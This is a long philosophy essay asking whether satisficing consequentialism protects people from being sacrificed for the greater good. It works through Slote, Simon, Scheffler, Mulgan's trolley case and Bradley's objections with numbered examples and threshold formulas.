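# Does satisficing stop a moral agent from sacrificing people for the good?

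## What satisficing is and why it looked like a guard against moral extremism

Satisficing consequentialism is the view that an act is right if its consequences are good enough, and that less than the best is sometimes good enough. The American philosopher Michael Slote introduced it in his 1984 paper "Satisficing Consequentialism" as an alternative to maximizing consequentialism, which holds that an act is right only if no available alternative has better consequences. Few philosophers have adopted it, and Slater writes in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* that it has been widely rejected for more than twenty years.

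Part of satisficing's appeal comes from a fear about maximizing. An agent who must always bring about the best result may have to sacrifice someone, which here means seriously harming them, without their consent, in order to benefit others. An agent who may settle for a good enough result looks safer. Whether that agent is safer depends on what a "good enough" rule changes in consequentialism.

### Two claims inside consequentialism

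In a consequentialist theory, some things are good in themselves, and whether an act is right depends only on how well it promotes those things. In classical utilitarianism, the best-known example, the good is pleasure or happiness, and the right act is the one that produces the most of it.

Slote began in 1984 by arguing that philosophers had come to accept two separate claims as if they were one. The first is that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, and the second is that an act is right only if it has the best consequences. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second.

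Let V(a) be the value of the consequences of an act a, and let V* be the highest value that any available act would produce. For a maximizer, a is right only if V(a) = V*, while for a satisficer, a is right if V(a) ≥ T. The threshold T is the level of value at which an outcome counts as good enough, and it may be lower than V*. The permitted shortfall is the gap between V* and the value of the worst outcome the rule allows. Both conditions depend only on the value of outcomes, so the satisficer is still fully a consequentialist.

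The usual reason for wanting such a gap is the demandingness objection, which says that maximizing consequentialism requires too much self-sacrifice. Turri gives the standard case in *Satisficing*. Suppose the best outcome would require you to give nearly everything you own to charity and live in poverty afterwards. A maximizer has to conclude that keeping the money is wrong, which many people find absurd. With a threshold, a donation of $100 might be good enough. Turri adds that satisficing only opens this possibility. A satisficer who set the threshold very high would ask almost as much of people as a maximizer does.

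Common sense also recognises supererogatory acts, those that go beyond duty. It holds that giving five percent of your income to famine relief is not wrong, and that giving fifty percent is better but optional. Maximizing rules out such acts, because it makes giving five percent wrong if you could give fifty percent with a better result.

### Simon's stopping rule

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, introduced the word "satisficing" to economics while trying to describe how people and firms actually choose. He was not proposing a moral theory. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he described the rational chooser of classical economics as someone who knows every option, can compute the consequences of each, and can compare them all on one consistent scale. Simon thought real decision-makers could do none of this in situations of any complexity, so he looked for a procedure they could follow.

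A satisficer first sets an aspiration level, Simon's term for the result a decision-maker aims to reach before ending its search. The satisficer then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon gave the example of a house seller who decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. Both $16,000 and $25,000 would then satisfy him, which invites the objection that any sensible person would prefer $25,000. Simon's first answer was that the seller may never face that choice, because offers can arrive in sequence and he may have to accept or refuse each one before he hears the next. Simon also used chess, where sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal variations. In two positions that he tried, looking for a clearly won position rather than the best move cut the lines worth examining to fewer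 than 100.

Satisficing in this sense is a way of coping with ignorance. Simon's paper also derives the optimal acceptance price for a seller who knows the probabilities of all future offers, which on any given day equals the price he could expect to get by holding out. The rougher aspiration level, which moves up or down as offers come in, is for a seller who lacks that knowledge. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than sixty years of later research and drew a similar distinction. They found that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the chooser knows the risks, but can be highly effective under uncertainty.

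Simon wrote that a firm aware of several options at or above its aspiration level will choose the best of them. His procedure does not require anyone to reject a better option they already know about.

### Slote's stronger version

Slote thought that a reasonable person might decline a better option even when it takes no effort to find and has no drawbacks, which Simon's firm would not do. He argued this at length outside morality, in lectures at Stanford about choices where only the chooser's own good is at stake. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, starts with a house seller who is content with a satisfactory price and then turns to an afternoon at the office. You have had a good lunch and are neither hungry nor full. A refrigerator beside your desk holds free snacks, and you know you would enjoy one. You are not dieting or busy, and you have no dinner to spoil. You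 leave the snack where it is because you are fine as you are.

Slote carefully distinguished this attitude from asceticism and from Epicurean moderation. An ascetic keeps his satisfactions to a minimum, whereas the moderate person wants to be satisfied and wants more, but only up to a point. The Epicureans praised moderation as a means to a more pleasant life overall, while Slote's moderation is not for the sake of anything else.

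A snack is so small a thing that a critic may doubt whether the person who declines it regards it as a good at all. Slote therefore gave an example with more at stake. The hero of a fairy tale is offered one wish and asks for enough money to keep himself and his family comfortable for life. He could have asked for more and knows that he would be better off with it, yet readers do not usually think him a fool. He may be afraid of offending whoever grants the wish, or of being corrupted by riches, in which case he is still maximizing, on a broader view of his own good. Slote agreed that such motives are possible but denied that they must always be present. His evidence is that readers find the wish understandable, which shows at most that they do not find the choice irrational and gives the hero no positive reason to prefer less.

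The 1984 paper gives two parallel moral examples. In one, the manager of a resort hotel finds late one evening that a family's car has broken down outside and that they cannot pay for a room. She goes down the list of empty cabins and gives them, for free, the first one that is in good repair and large enough, without checking whether a nicer one is available. Slote thought most people would call her act benevolent and see nothing wrong with it, although she could have done something better. In the other example, the gods grant a wish to a warrior who is dying of his wounds after fighting well. He asks that his family be comfortably off rather than as well off as possible.

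The hotel case supports Slote less than it seems to. Reading the rest of the list takes time late in the evening, and a maximizer can take that time into account, so the manager may be satisficing only in Simon's sense. The warrior is the purer case, because asking for a larger fortune would take no longer. It is therefore the one that invites the question Philip Pettit pressed against Slote, of what reason anyone could have for choosing the worse option. More important for the question of sacrifice, nobody in either story is harmed. The people who end up with less than they might have had still receive a gift, though a somewhat smaller one.

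### The worry about moral zeal

The fear that maximizing leads to atrocity rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a plan would produce a good of size G but cause N deaths, and each death counts as a loss of c. If the value of the outcome determines what is right, and the agent must always choose the better outcome, then the agent must carry out the plan rather than do nothing whenever G is greater than N × c. For any number of deaths, there is some G large enough to require the plan. An agent who believes that the lasting happiness of humankind is at stake will accept any number of deaths to secure it.

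The British philosopher and historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin thought that this reasoning lay behind much of the political killing of the twentieth century. In his 1988 essay "The Pursuit of the Ideal", he wrote that if a final solution to all human problems were possible, no sacrifice could be too great to achieve it. He attributed that faith to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao.

Berlin answered that the ideal society cannot be achieved, because values such as liberty and equality, or justice and mercy, conflict, and no society could have all of them in full. Even successful reforms create new problems. In a passage that Philosophy Break quotes, children enjoy the freedom and comfort their parents longed for but face new troubles caused by those achievements. People sacrificed for the ideal would therefore certainly die, but the ideal would never be achieved. Berlin recommended compromise instead.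 In another text, which Schneiderman (2014) reproduces on his blog, he wrote of trading so much liberty for so much equality, and he admitted that young idealists would find this too tame a cause to march for.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised a related worry in 2022 about effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. His essay "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous" argues that maximizing one thing puts everything else at risk, so it makes sense only for someone very sure of having picked the right thing. He thought effective altruists could neither reliably measure the good nor agree on what it is, but that most of them avoided the danger because they were moderate in practice, whatever their principles implied. The collapse in November 2022 of the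 cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was among the movement's largest donors, left Karnofsky more concerned about these dangers and less willing to stand by the reassuring part of the essay.

Both warnings are largely about error, and a maximizer can accept much of them. If the plan has only a probability p of working, its expected benefit is p × G, and a maximizer persuaded by Berlin will set p very low. This makes massacres harder to justify but does not set a limit, because a large enough G makes up for any fixed p, and people in the grip of an ideal tend to estimate both highly.

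Satisficing seemed to offer a firmer guard because it changes the rule itself. The zealot's reasoning depends on the premise that a better outcome is always obligatory. Satisficing rejects that premise, so an agent who has reached a decent result no longer has to pursue the rest of G, however large it is. This gives a principled basis to Karnofsky's hope for moderate people, and it makes the moderation that Slote admired in the man who leaves the snack alone morally permissible.

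### Permissions and side constraints

Slote's purpose was not to protect victims, however. In the Stanford lectures, he defended moderation in the pursuit of one's own good, where there is no victim to protect. In the 1984 paper, he sought a consequentialism that demands less of people and is closer to ordinary judgments, such as that the hotel manager did right. He noted there that ordinary morality also differs from maximizing by restricting what a person may do to others for the sake of the best result. He did not build those restrictions into his theory, which remained a pure consequentialism in which the rightness of an act depends only on outcomes.

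Such a restriction is commonly called a side constraint, a term that Robert Nozick made standard in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It forbids a kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, even when the act would produce more good. A side constraint against killing differs from the goal of minimizing killings, which would lead someone to kill one innocent person to prevent two other murders. The constraint forbids this because it governs the person's own acts, not the total number of killings.

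Suppose an agent can save five strangers only by killing a sixth. Under maximizing consequentialism, if five lives outweigh one and nothing else is at stake, the agent must kill. If we add a permission to do less than the best, with a threshold low enough that refusing to kill counts as good enough, the agent may refuse. But the agent may also kill, since an outcome better than a good enough one is also good enough. The permission therefore makes morality less demanding without protecting the sixth stranger. If we instead add a side constraint against killing, the stranger is protected because the killing is wrong whatever the numbers. Without the permission, though, the agent must still bring about the best result possible by other means, even if that takes all their spare money.

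The idea of "good enough" could itself include some protection for individuals, and Simon's 1955 paper provides a way to do this. For decisions that a group makes together, Simon gave each member a separate pay-off, V₁, V₂ and so on, and counted a result as satisfactory only if every pay-off reached its own level, Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for all i. One member's gain, however large, therefore cannot make up for another's falling below the required level. Slote's threshold applies to the value of the outcome as a whole, so a big enough gain elsewhere can offset the loss to a victim.

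## Which sacrifices a "good enough" rule permits and which it requires

A satisficer may be permitted to sacrifice someone, and in some situations required to, because gains to other people can offset the victim's loss. Lowering the threshold can remove the requirement but does not affect the permission.

### Every act open to a maximizer is open to a satisficer

Suppose a maximizer and a satisficer face the same options and rank the outcomes in the same way. If the satisficer's threshold T is no higher than V*, the value of the best available outcome, then the best option meets the threshold and both agents may choose it.

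If T is higher than V*, no option reaches it, so the rule needs a further clause. Slater's definition in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* includes one, since it permits an act if it either maximizes the good or has a good enough outcome. In every situation, the satisficer may then do anything the maximizer may do, and usually other things too.

Maximizing requires killing someone when that has the best outcome. Satisficing can remove this duty, but it still permits the killing however low the threshold is, because lowering the threshold only adds permissible options.

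Peter Vallentyne's *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006) states the general principle behind this result. It attributes two claims to every consequentialist theory of right action, including maximizing and satisficing theories. Supervenience is the claim that the value of the consequences fully determines which acts are permissible. Value Promotion is the claim that if one act is permissible and a second act has more value, the second is permissible too. To protect a victim whose death would produce the best outcome, a theory has to forbid the better act while allowing a worse one, which Value Promotion rules out.

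Vallentyne objects that maximizing asks too much of people and leaves them too little freedom, and he thinks a satisficing requirement would fix this. His other objection applies to satisficing as well. He holds that killing an innocent person against her will to make a million happy people slightly happier would be wrong, but no version of "good enough" makes it wrong if the total comes out higher.

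Philosophers often treat these complaints as one. Kagan (1984), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, gives an example from David Heyd's book on supererogation, which argues that just as justice forbids punishing an innocent man to save many lives, it also forbids requiring anyone to work ceaselessly for the welfare of others. Kagan replied that society might be wrong to impose a sacrifice on someone who nonetheless has a moral duty to make it. The two questions also differ because an agent with no duty to impose a sacrifice on someone else may still be free to impose it.

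### When sacrifice stays obligatory

An act is obligatory when nothing else is permissible, so a satisficer must sacrifice someone only when every permissible option involves a sacrifice. Let R be the value of the best outcome the agent can reach without sacrificing anyone, and K the value of the best outcome the agent can reach by sacrificing someone. If R ≥ T, the agent may refuse, however much larger K is. The duty remains in two situations:

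- **Only a sacrifice reaches the threshold (R < T ≤ K).** The agent does not have to choose the most valuable sacrifice, but has to choose one that is good enough.
- **Nothing reaches the threshold, and a sacrifice gives the best result (R < K < T).** The rule falls back on maximizing, so the agent must carry out the sacrifice with the best result.

A satisficer could drop the fallback and accept that every option is wrong when the threshold is out of reach. This would not protect the victim, because killing and refusing to kill would both be wrong, and the rule would give no reason to prefer refusing.

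These conditions limit the protection that satisficing seemed to offer against the zealot. If the threshold is a fixed level of value, an agent may turn down a murderous plan only when the world is already good enough without it, and revolutionaries tend to think it isn't. If a satisficer finds the present intolerable and believes the plan would lift the world above the threshold, even counting the deaths, she must carry out the plan or do something else that reaches the threshold. If every such alternative also involves killing, then killing is obligatory. A fixed threshold therefore gives the least protection in wars and famines, when R is low and people are most likely to propose sacrificing someone.

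### The transplant case in numbers

A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs. A healthy bystander has organs that would save all five, and the surgeon can kill him without anyone finding out. Slater cites this case as a long-standing objection to maximizers, whose theory permits and even requires the murder. Maximizers can reply that the murder at least produces the best outcome, and that our intuitions mislead us here because murders usually have terrible consequences.

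Here the value of an outcome is the number of these six people alive at the end, ignoring all other effects. Five are alive if the surgeon kills the bystander and one if the surgeon refrains, so a maximizer has to kill the bystander.

A satisficer with a threshold of 1 may kill or refrain. With a threshold above 1 and up to 5, only killing is good enough, so the surgeon must kill. A threshold of 6 would require everyone to survive, which the surgeon cannot bring about, so the fallback applies and the surgeon must again kill. Killing is therefore permissible at every threshold, and raising the threshold above 1 makes it obligatory.

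A threshold of 1 also has an unwelcome result in another case. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug. She can divide it among five patients, who will all live, or give it all to a sixth patient, who needs the whole dose. The outcomes are again 5 alive or 1 alive. Under Supervenience, two choices with the same pattern of values must receive the same verdicts, so a threshold of 1 also lets the doctor save one patient and leave five to die. Most people think that the doctor should save the five and that the surgeon should not kill. No threshold on the number of survivors gives both verdicts, because any threshold that requires the doctor to save the five also requires the surgeon to kill.

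A consequentialist might instead change the ranking by treating a killing as worse than a death from disease. Suppose the killing counts as an extra loss of 5. The transplant's outcome is then worth 0 and the outcome of refraining is still worth 1, so a maximizer must refrain. A satisficer with the same ranking and a threshold of 0 may still kill the bystander, because satisficing permits any act whose outcome meets the threshold.

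### A threshold that depends on the other options

Many satisficers would rather not fix a number in advance, because what counts as good enough seems to depend on what an agent can achieve. One such rule permits any shortfall up to some fraction f of the range from the best available outcome, B, to the worst, W. An act is then permissible if

V(a) ≥ B − f × (B − W), where f is less than 1.

When the options differ in value, this rule never permits the worst one, because the worst option falls short of the best by the whole range and the permitted shortfall is always smaller than that. In a choice between two unequal options, the rule therefore requires the better one, as maximizing does, however large f is. In the transplant case the threshold is 5 − 4f, which stays above 1 for every f below 1, so the rule requires the surgeon to kill.

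Now suppose the surgeon could also kill all six people, leaving 0 alive. Even though nobody is considering this option, it extends the range of outcomes. The threshold becomes 5 − 5f, and refraining meets it if f is at least 0.8.

| Fraction f | Threshold with two options | Refraining (1 alive) | Threshold if killing all six is also possible | Refraining (1 alive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | wrong | 2.5 | wrong |
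| 0.8 | 1.8 | wrong | 1 | permissible |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | wrong | 0.5 | permissible |

When f is 0.8, a surgeon has a duty to kill the bystander unless the surgeon could also massacre the ward. This violates what choice theorists call contraction consistency, the principle that an option that is acceptable on a longer list should stay acceptable when other options are removed.

The principle does allow an added option to make another one wrong. Paying for one child's treatment may seem fine until you learn that the same money would treat two, which is then what you ought to do instead. In the surgeon's case, however, adding a worse option makes a wrong act permissible, even though being able to kill all six gives him no reason to think better of letting five patients die. Someone might reply that the surgeon deserves credit for doing much better than the worst he could have done, but by that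 standard people would constantly earn moral credit for not committing massacres.

The effect is also large. Suppose there are 100 people in the hospital, including the six, and the surgeon could kill everyone. Killing only the bystander leaves 99 alive, refraining leaves 95, and the worst option leaves none. Refraining is now permissible once f reaches 4/99, about 0.04. The more destruction an agent could cause, the less good the rule requires. A satisficer could exclude far-fetched options from the range, but would then need a principle for choosing which ones. In this case, that choice would determine whether the surgeon has to kill.

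Other formulas have similar problems. Vallentyne mentions a threshold of 80 percent of the highest available value, which does not depend on the worst option. In the transplant case that threshold is 4 survivors, so the surgeon must kill. But if we count everyone in a town of 1,000, 999 people survive if the surgeon kills and 995 if the surgeon refrains, so refraining easily passes, although the choice has no effect on the other 994 people. He also mentions requiring an option at least as good as 80 percent of those available. Refraining fails that test when there are only two options, but passes if the surgeon has three more that are worse, such as three different ways of killing everyone.

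Ben Bradley, who has compared many such formulas, focuses more on what they permit than on what they require. As a rule about duty, a fixed threshold at least keeps the surgeon's obligations from depending on a massacre that nobody intends. But it gives up the idea that what is good enough depends on what the agent can achieve. It also permits the surgeon to refuse in the transplant case only if it is low enough to let the doctor save one patient instead of five.

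### Scheffler's prerogative and Kagan's rich uncle

Another way to relax maximizing is to let the permitted shortfall depend on how much the agent would lose by choosing the better option. *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (Scheffler 1982) calls this an agent-centred prerogative. Each agent may give their own interests up to M times the weight of anyone else's. Suppose an agent prefers an act with a worse overall result than some alternative. Let D be the net loss to other people if the agent does the preferred act instead of the alternative, and let c be the net loss to the agent if they do the alternative instead. The preferred act is permissible if D ≤ M × c for every better alternative. If M is 1, this is ordinary maximizing, and as M grows the rule moves towards egoism.

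Nobody has to use the extra weight, so an agent may always choose the act with the best overall outcome. Scheffler intended this. He considered it deeply plausible that one may always do what is best overall, and he thought this explained why utilitarianism had survived so much criticism. He found it surprisingly hard to justify "agent-centred restrictions", his term for restrictions that forbid the best act, including side constraints. He therefore explored "hybrid" theories that have the prerogative without the restrictions. The result about permissions holds for these theories too.

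In the transplant case, 4 more people die if the surgeon refrains from killing the bystander. He may refrain if 4 ≤ M × c, where c is the harm he would suffer by killing, in horror, guilt and risk. If M is 20, that harm has to be equivalent to at least a fifth of a life. A callous surgeon who is certain he won't be caught would lose nothing by killing, so he would have a duty to kill.

Kagan objected that the prerogative also permits harm for selfish reasons, because it takes account of how much others lose but not of whether the agent causes the loss. Most of us believe we don't have to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. For the prerogative to permit keeping the money, M must be large enough that M times the cost of losing $10,000 is at least as great as the loss of a life. But then a man may also kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000, because the loss to others and the cost to the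 agent appear to be the same in both cases. A maximizer would condemn this murder, since a life is worth more than the inheritance, so a permission meant to relieve agents of burdens also widens what they may do to other people.

Scheffler replied in the 1992 essay "Prerogatives Without Restrictions", which he later added to the book. He accepted that if you may allow a harm to avoid a burden, then, other things being equal, you may also inflict an equal harm to avoid an equal burden. But he argued that the burdens are seldom equal. Preventing people in distant countries from starving would take a great deal of your money and restrict how you live, whereas not sending them poisoned food is almost no burden. You may therefore be permitted to let them starve without being permitted to poison them.

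He made a similar point about the uncle. The two choices involve the same sum but affect the agent's interests differently. Giving up money you already have usually hurts more than failing to gain the same amount. The murderer would also face fear, shame, the risk of prison and perhaps lasting damage to his character. For a typical person, killing a relative to inherit $10,000 is therefore much worse for his own interests than keeping $10,000 that is legally his. So an M that permits people to keep their money need not permit them to kill for it.

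Under this reply, the prerogative permits fewer murders, but it still permits some. If c is what the inheritance is worth to the killer and s is what he loses by committing the murder, the killing is permissible when D ≤ M × (c − s). For most people s is large, but it is small for someone who has no conscience and is confident of escaping, and a larger inheritance would increase c. Scheffler explicitly set psychopaths aside, but they are among the people an uncle most needs protection from.

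Scheffler also suggested changing the prerogative so that it prohibits harming people whenever the harm does not produce the best overall outcome. In his example, a man named Edward has three options. The first is his favourite. It harms nobody and has the worst overall result, though not one bad enough for the prerogative to exclude it. The second has a better result but requires Edward to harm someone and give up some of what he wants. The third has the best result but requires an extraordinary sacrifice from him. Under this prohibition, Edward may choose the first or third option but not the second. Scheffler added that the same would be true if the third option also required Edward to harm someone.

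The prohibition protects the uncle, because killing him makes the overall outcome worse, but not the bystander in the hospital, whose death would produce the best outcome. Some of Scheffler's critics concluded from such cases that any departure from consequentialism was a mistake. Others concluded that prerogatives need restrictions alongside them. *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005), for example, argues that because each person has a prerogative not to sacrifice herself, there are constraints against suppressing other people's use of theirs.

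### What decides between the permissible options

Satisficing helps an agent who is reluctant to sacrifice someone. Under maximizing, a surgeon who cannot bring himself to kill one bystander to save five people has done wrong. If refraining is good enough, he can refuse without having to show that five deaths are better than one.

A maximizer with a less complete ranking of outcomes could reach the same position. Vallentyne points out that if two outcomes are incomparable whenever one is better for some people and worse for others, many options will have no better alternative, and a maximizer may choose any of them. The transplant is better for the five and worse for the bystander, so the surgeon may either kill the bystander or refrain. In *Rethinking Demandingness*, Case denies that satisficing is any less demanding than maximizing.

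When an agent may either kill or refuse, the satisficing rule does not determine which the agent does. Vallentyne separates reasons that bear on whether an act is permissible from those that only make it more or less desirable. Above the threshold, the value of the outcome may affect only an act's desirability, so a better outcome can still be a reason for an act that isn't required. In the transplant case, that reason favours killing. Vallentyne defines a supererogatory act as one that is optional, is significantly more valuable than some permissible alternative, and involves a significant sacrifice by the agent. If the surgeon has a threshold of 1 and would suffer badly from having killed, murdering the bystander fits this definition. Vallentyne avoids this conclusion because he also believes in rights against being killed, but a pure satisficer would have to call the murder supererogatory.

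The outcome then depends on how the agent chooses among good enough options. An agent who picks the best of them will kill the bystander, as a maximizer would. An agent who takes the first good enough option that comes to mind will kill if the transplant comes to mind first. If personal preference decides, a squeamish surgeon will refrain, but an ambitious one may kill. Picking at random between the two options gives the bystander an even chance of surviving.

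An agent could also adopt a policy of never sacrificing anyone when a harmless option is good enough. This would protect the bystander whenever R ≥ T. But the policy favours the worse outcome because the better one involves sacrificing someone, and satisficing doesn't require this policy. If it is only a personal preference, another surgeon with the same threshold but a different preference may kill the bystander without doing anything wrong.

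## How the rule permits harm that does no good

A surgeon who kills a bystander for his organs at least saves five people who would otherwise die. A satisficing rule can also permit a killing when the agent could have saved the same people without it. Such harm is gratuitous, meaning that the agent could have brought about a better outcome without it, at no extra sacrifice. Slater traces the wide rejection of satisficing consequentialism to the philosopher Tim Mulgan, who showed that the theory allows such acts.

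### Mary on the bridge

Mulgan's best-known case comes from his 2001 paper "How Satisficers Get Away with Murder", and Turri describes it in full before replying to it in *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*. A trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff, and all ten will die unless someone stops it. A woman named Mary is on a bridge over the track with a heavy sandbag, a light sandbag and an innocent bystander named Bob. Mary knows the outcome of each of her options, and none would require any sacrifice from her.

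| What Mary does | What happens | Alive, out of Bob and the ten passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Throws the heavy sandbag | The trolley stops and nobody dies | 11 |
| Shoots Bob | His body covers the track and stops the trolley | 10 |
| Throws the light sandbag | The trolley teeters on the edge and two passengers fall to their deaths | 9 |
| Throws Bob | The trolley kills him, then teeters slightly, and one passenger falls to his death | 9 |
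| Does nothing | The trolley goes over the cliff | 1 |

Mary should throw the heavy sandbag, and Turri agrees with Mulgan that any theory that lets her do something else is false. Suppose a satisficer measures value by the number of survivors and permits a shortfall from the best outcome of up to 20 percent of the range between the best and worst outcomes. The range is 11 − 1 = 10, so the permitted shortfall is 2 and the threshold is 9 survivors. Every option except doing nothing meets that threshold, so Mary may shoot Bob or throw him in front of the trolley, even though she could throw the heavy sandbag instead.

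Mary can't plead ignorance or lack of time, so Simon's kind of satisficing would not excuse her. In his Oxford thesis, *The Demands of Consequentialism*, Mulgan (1994) gave the name "blatant" satisficing to knowingly taking a worse option because it is good enough. Only a rule that allows this, as Slote's does, would let Mary shoot Bob.

### Mulgan's argument, premise by premise

Turri reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

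1. It is wrong for Mary to shoot Bob.
2. Satisficing consequentialism permits her to throw the light sandbag, because the outcome is good enough.
3. If one act has a good enough outcome, so does any act whose outcome is at least as good.
4. The outcome of shooting Bob is at least as good as the outcome of throwing the light sandbag.
5. Satisficing consequentialism therefore permits her to shoot Bob.

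According to premise 1, shooting Bob is wrong, so the theory must be false. The argument is valid, so a satisficer who accepts premise 1 has to reject premise 2, 3 or 4.

Premise 3 is hard to reject because it follows from having a threshold. If 9 survivors are enough, so are 10. This is Vallentyne's principle of Value Promotion again, and a satisficer who rejected it would no longer be using "good enough" to mean a level of value.

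Premise 4 assumes that a murder is no worse than any other death. Suppose we count the killing of Bob as an extra loss of 5. Shooting him is then worth 10 − 5 = 5, which is below the threshold of 9. But this protects Bob only when the trolley carries few passengers. With 100 passengers, the best outcome is 101 survivors and the worst is 1, so allowing a 20 percent shortfall sets the threshold at 81. Shooting Bob is worth 100 − 5 = 95 and is permissible again. To protect him however many passengers there are, the extra loss would have to be unlimited, which would amount to a side constraint against killing.

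Turri himself rejects premise 2, arguing that an outcome is not good enough if Mary could have improved on it without giving up anything important to her. A satisficer who wants the threshold to depend only on the value of outcomes can't say this, and would have to raise the threshold instead. If the permitted shortfall is 10 percent of the range, the threshold rises to 10. Mary may then no longer use the light sandbag for the rescue, but she may still murder Bob by shooting him. If the permitted shortfall is below 10 percent, only throwing the heavy sandbag is good enough. With 100 passengers, the shortfall would have to be below 1 percent to protect Bob.

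Such a strict threshold defeats the purpose of satisficing. Slater argues that unless a threshold lets people do less than the best in many everyday situations, the theory is hardly less demanding than maximizing. But a threshold that lenient also permits acts that seem abhorrent.

Charitable giving shows how far apart the two aims are. On the common-sense view, people may give five percent of their income even if they could give fifty. If each dollar does the same amount of good and the worst option is to give nothing, someone who gives five percent falls short of the best option by 90 percent of the range between best and worst. A rule that permits this shortfall puts Mary's threshold at 11 − 9 = 2. It would then permit her to kill Bob and let eight of the ten passengers die.

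A satisficer might want to permit less than the best outcome in charity cases but not in trolley cases. A rule based only on value cannot always distinguish the two. Suppose a donor can save eleven people through one charity or ten through another that is special to her. Slater notes that many consequentialists want to let people favour such a charity even when it does somewhat less good. But if saving ten is good enough for the donor when she could have saved eleven, it is good enough for Mary too, unless something other than the number of survivors matters.

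### The couch and six versions of the rule

The problem can arise even when nobody is murdered or ends up badly off. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) described a wider fault that he called the gratuitous prevention of goodness, in which an agent replaces a better outcome with a worse one for no reason. Suppose that if you stay on your couch, the outcome will be worth +100, and if you get up and intervene, it will be worth only +20. A rule with a threshold of 20 permits you to intervene, although you gain nothing by it and 80 units of value are lost.

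Bradley formulated several versions of satisficing consequentialism and argued that all of them allow this sort of interference. The table lists six definitions of a good enough outcome. V(a) is the value of an act's consequences, B is the value of the best available outcome, S(a) is the value of the whole situation after the act, and wᵢ(a) is the resulting welfare of person i. The numbers are only illustrations.

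| Version | An act is permissible if | What an agent may then do for no reason |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute level | V(a) ≥ 20 | Reduce an outcome worth 100 to 20 |
| Fraction of the best | V(a) ≥ 0.8 × B | Reduce an outcome worth 100 to 80 |
| Distance from the best | V(a) ≥ B − 20 | Reduce an outcome worth 100 to 80 |
| Double form, with an absolute and a comparative test | V(a) ≥ 20 and V(a) ≥ B − 20 | Reduce an outcome worth 100 to 80 |
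| Resulting situation | S(a) ≥ 1,000 | Reduce a world worth 1,500 to 1,000 |
| Welfare floor | wᵢ(a) ≥ 20 for every person i | Reduce one person's welfare from 100 to 20 |

In all of these cases, the best outcome will come about if the agent does nothing, but the agent can reduce the outcome's value to the threshold. Changing the numbers changes how much good the agent may destroy, and that amount is zero only when the rule requires the best outcome.

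The absolute level puts no limit on the loss. If the best outcome were worth a million, the rule would still permit the person on the couch to reduce it to 20.

Requiring a fraction of the best keeps the permitted loss in proportion to what is at stake, but oddly, it gives the agent some freedom when good outcomes are available and none when every option is bad. If the best available outcome is worth −100, then 0.8 × B is −80, which no option reaches. The agent must then either maximize or do wrong whatever he does.

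Setting the threshold at a fixed distance of 20 below the best avoids this oddity and rules out any single loss greater than 20. It still permits harms that cause a loss of 20 or less, and an agent can repeat them. He may reduce the good from 100 to 80, and since the best he can now achieve is 80, he may next reduce it to 60. After five such acts no good is left, although each act was permissible when he did it.

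The double form requires an outcome to be good enough in both an absolute and a comparative sense. The stricter test sets the threshold, and the rule permits the agent to make the outcome worse down to that threshold. Accepting an act that passes either test would only make the rule more lenient.

A satisficer could instead judge an act by how good the whole situation is afterwards. Mulgan noticed that such a rule does not require an agent to do any good if things are already satisfactory. Some people may welcome that, but the rule also permits the agent to destroy any good above the threshold. In a world worth 1,500 units, with a threshold of 1,000, an agent could commit fifty pointless murders if each one reduced the total by 10.

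The welfare floor protects individuals best. It works like the separate pay-off levels Simon proposed for group decisions. If death puts a person below the floor, this version gives the right answer in Mary's case, because only the heavy sandbag keeps all eleven people above the floor.

The agent may still take from people well above the floor everything that makes their lives better than adequate, even if nobody benefits. If welfare means how well a whole life has gone, a man of seventy who has had a happy life may already have passed the floor, and he would remain above it if the agent killed him.

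The floor also creates a problem when nobody can keep everyone above it. In the transplant case, someone dies whatever the surgeon does, so if the rule then falls back on maximizing, the surgeon must kill the bystander. A similar problem arises for the world as a whole, because no agent can lift everyone out of poverty. Mulgan considered the related idea that you have done enough only when each person you could help has received enough. He concluded that in practice this is just as demanding as maximizing, since there would always be someone left to help.

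### Doing and allowing

If satisficing permits such things, it is puzzling that Slote's examples seem so reasonable. One explanation is that they are omissions. The hotel manager does not look for a nicer cabin, and the dying warrior does not ask for a larger fortune, but neither acts to prevent a better outcome.

Suppose we change the hotel story so that a clerk has already given the stranded family the nicest empty cabin. The manager then takes back the key and moves them to a plainer one for no reason. The family ends up in the same cabin as in Slote's version, and the same nicer cabin stays empty. Few people would now call her benevolent, but under a rule based only on outcomes, we have to judge the two managers alike.

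A satisficer might therefore try to permit people to allow a worse outcome without permitting them to bring one about, but this is hard to write into the rule. One approach counts only the good an agent produces by acting. But that reverses the verdicts in the couch case. The person who stays on the couch does nothing, so the +100 that follows does not count in his favour and his score is 0. If he gets up and intervenes, he produces +20, which reaches the threshold, so the rule now requires him to get up and make things worse.

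Another approach lets people fall short of the best only by omission, so anyone who acts must do the best they can. This correctly forbids the man on the couch to intervene. But it also forbids the hotel manager to give away an ordinary cabin when a better one is free. It has a perverse result for donors too. If keeping all your money is a good enough omission, you may give nothing, but you do wrong if you give $100 when you could have given $200.

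A more careful version compares each act with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. An act is permissible if it is good enough and no worse than doing nothing:

V(a) ≥ T and V(a) ≥ V(doing nothing).

This handles the couch case, since 20 is less than 100. It also forbids the manager to move the family, and lets people give modestly to charity. But it does not protect Bob. Ten people survive if Mary shoots him, compared with one if she does nothing. That is a great improvement, so the rule still permits the shooting.

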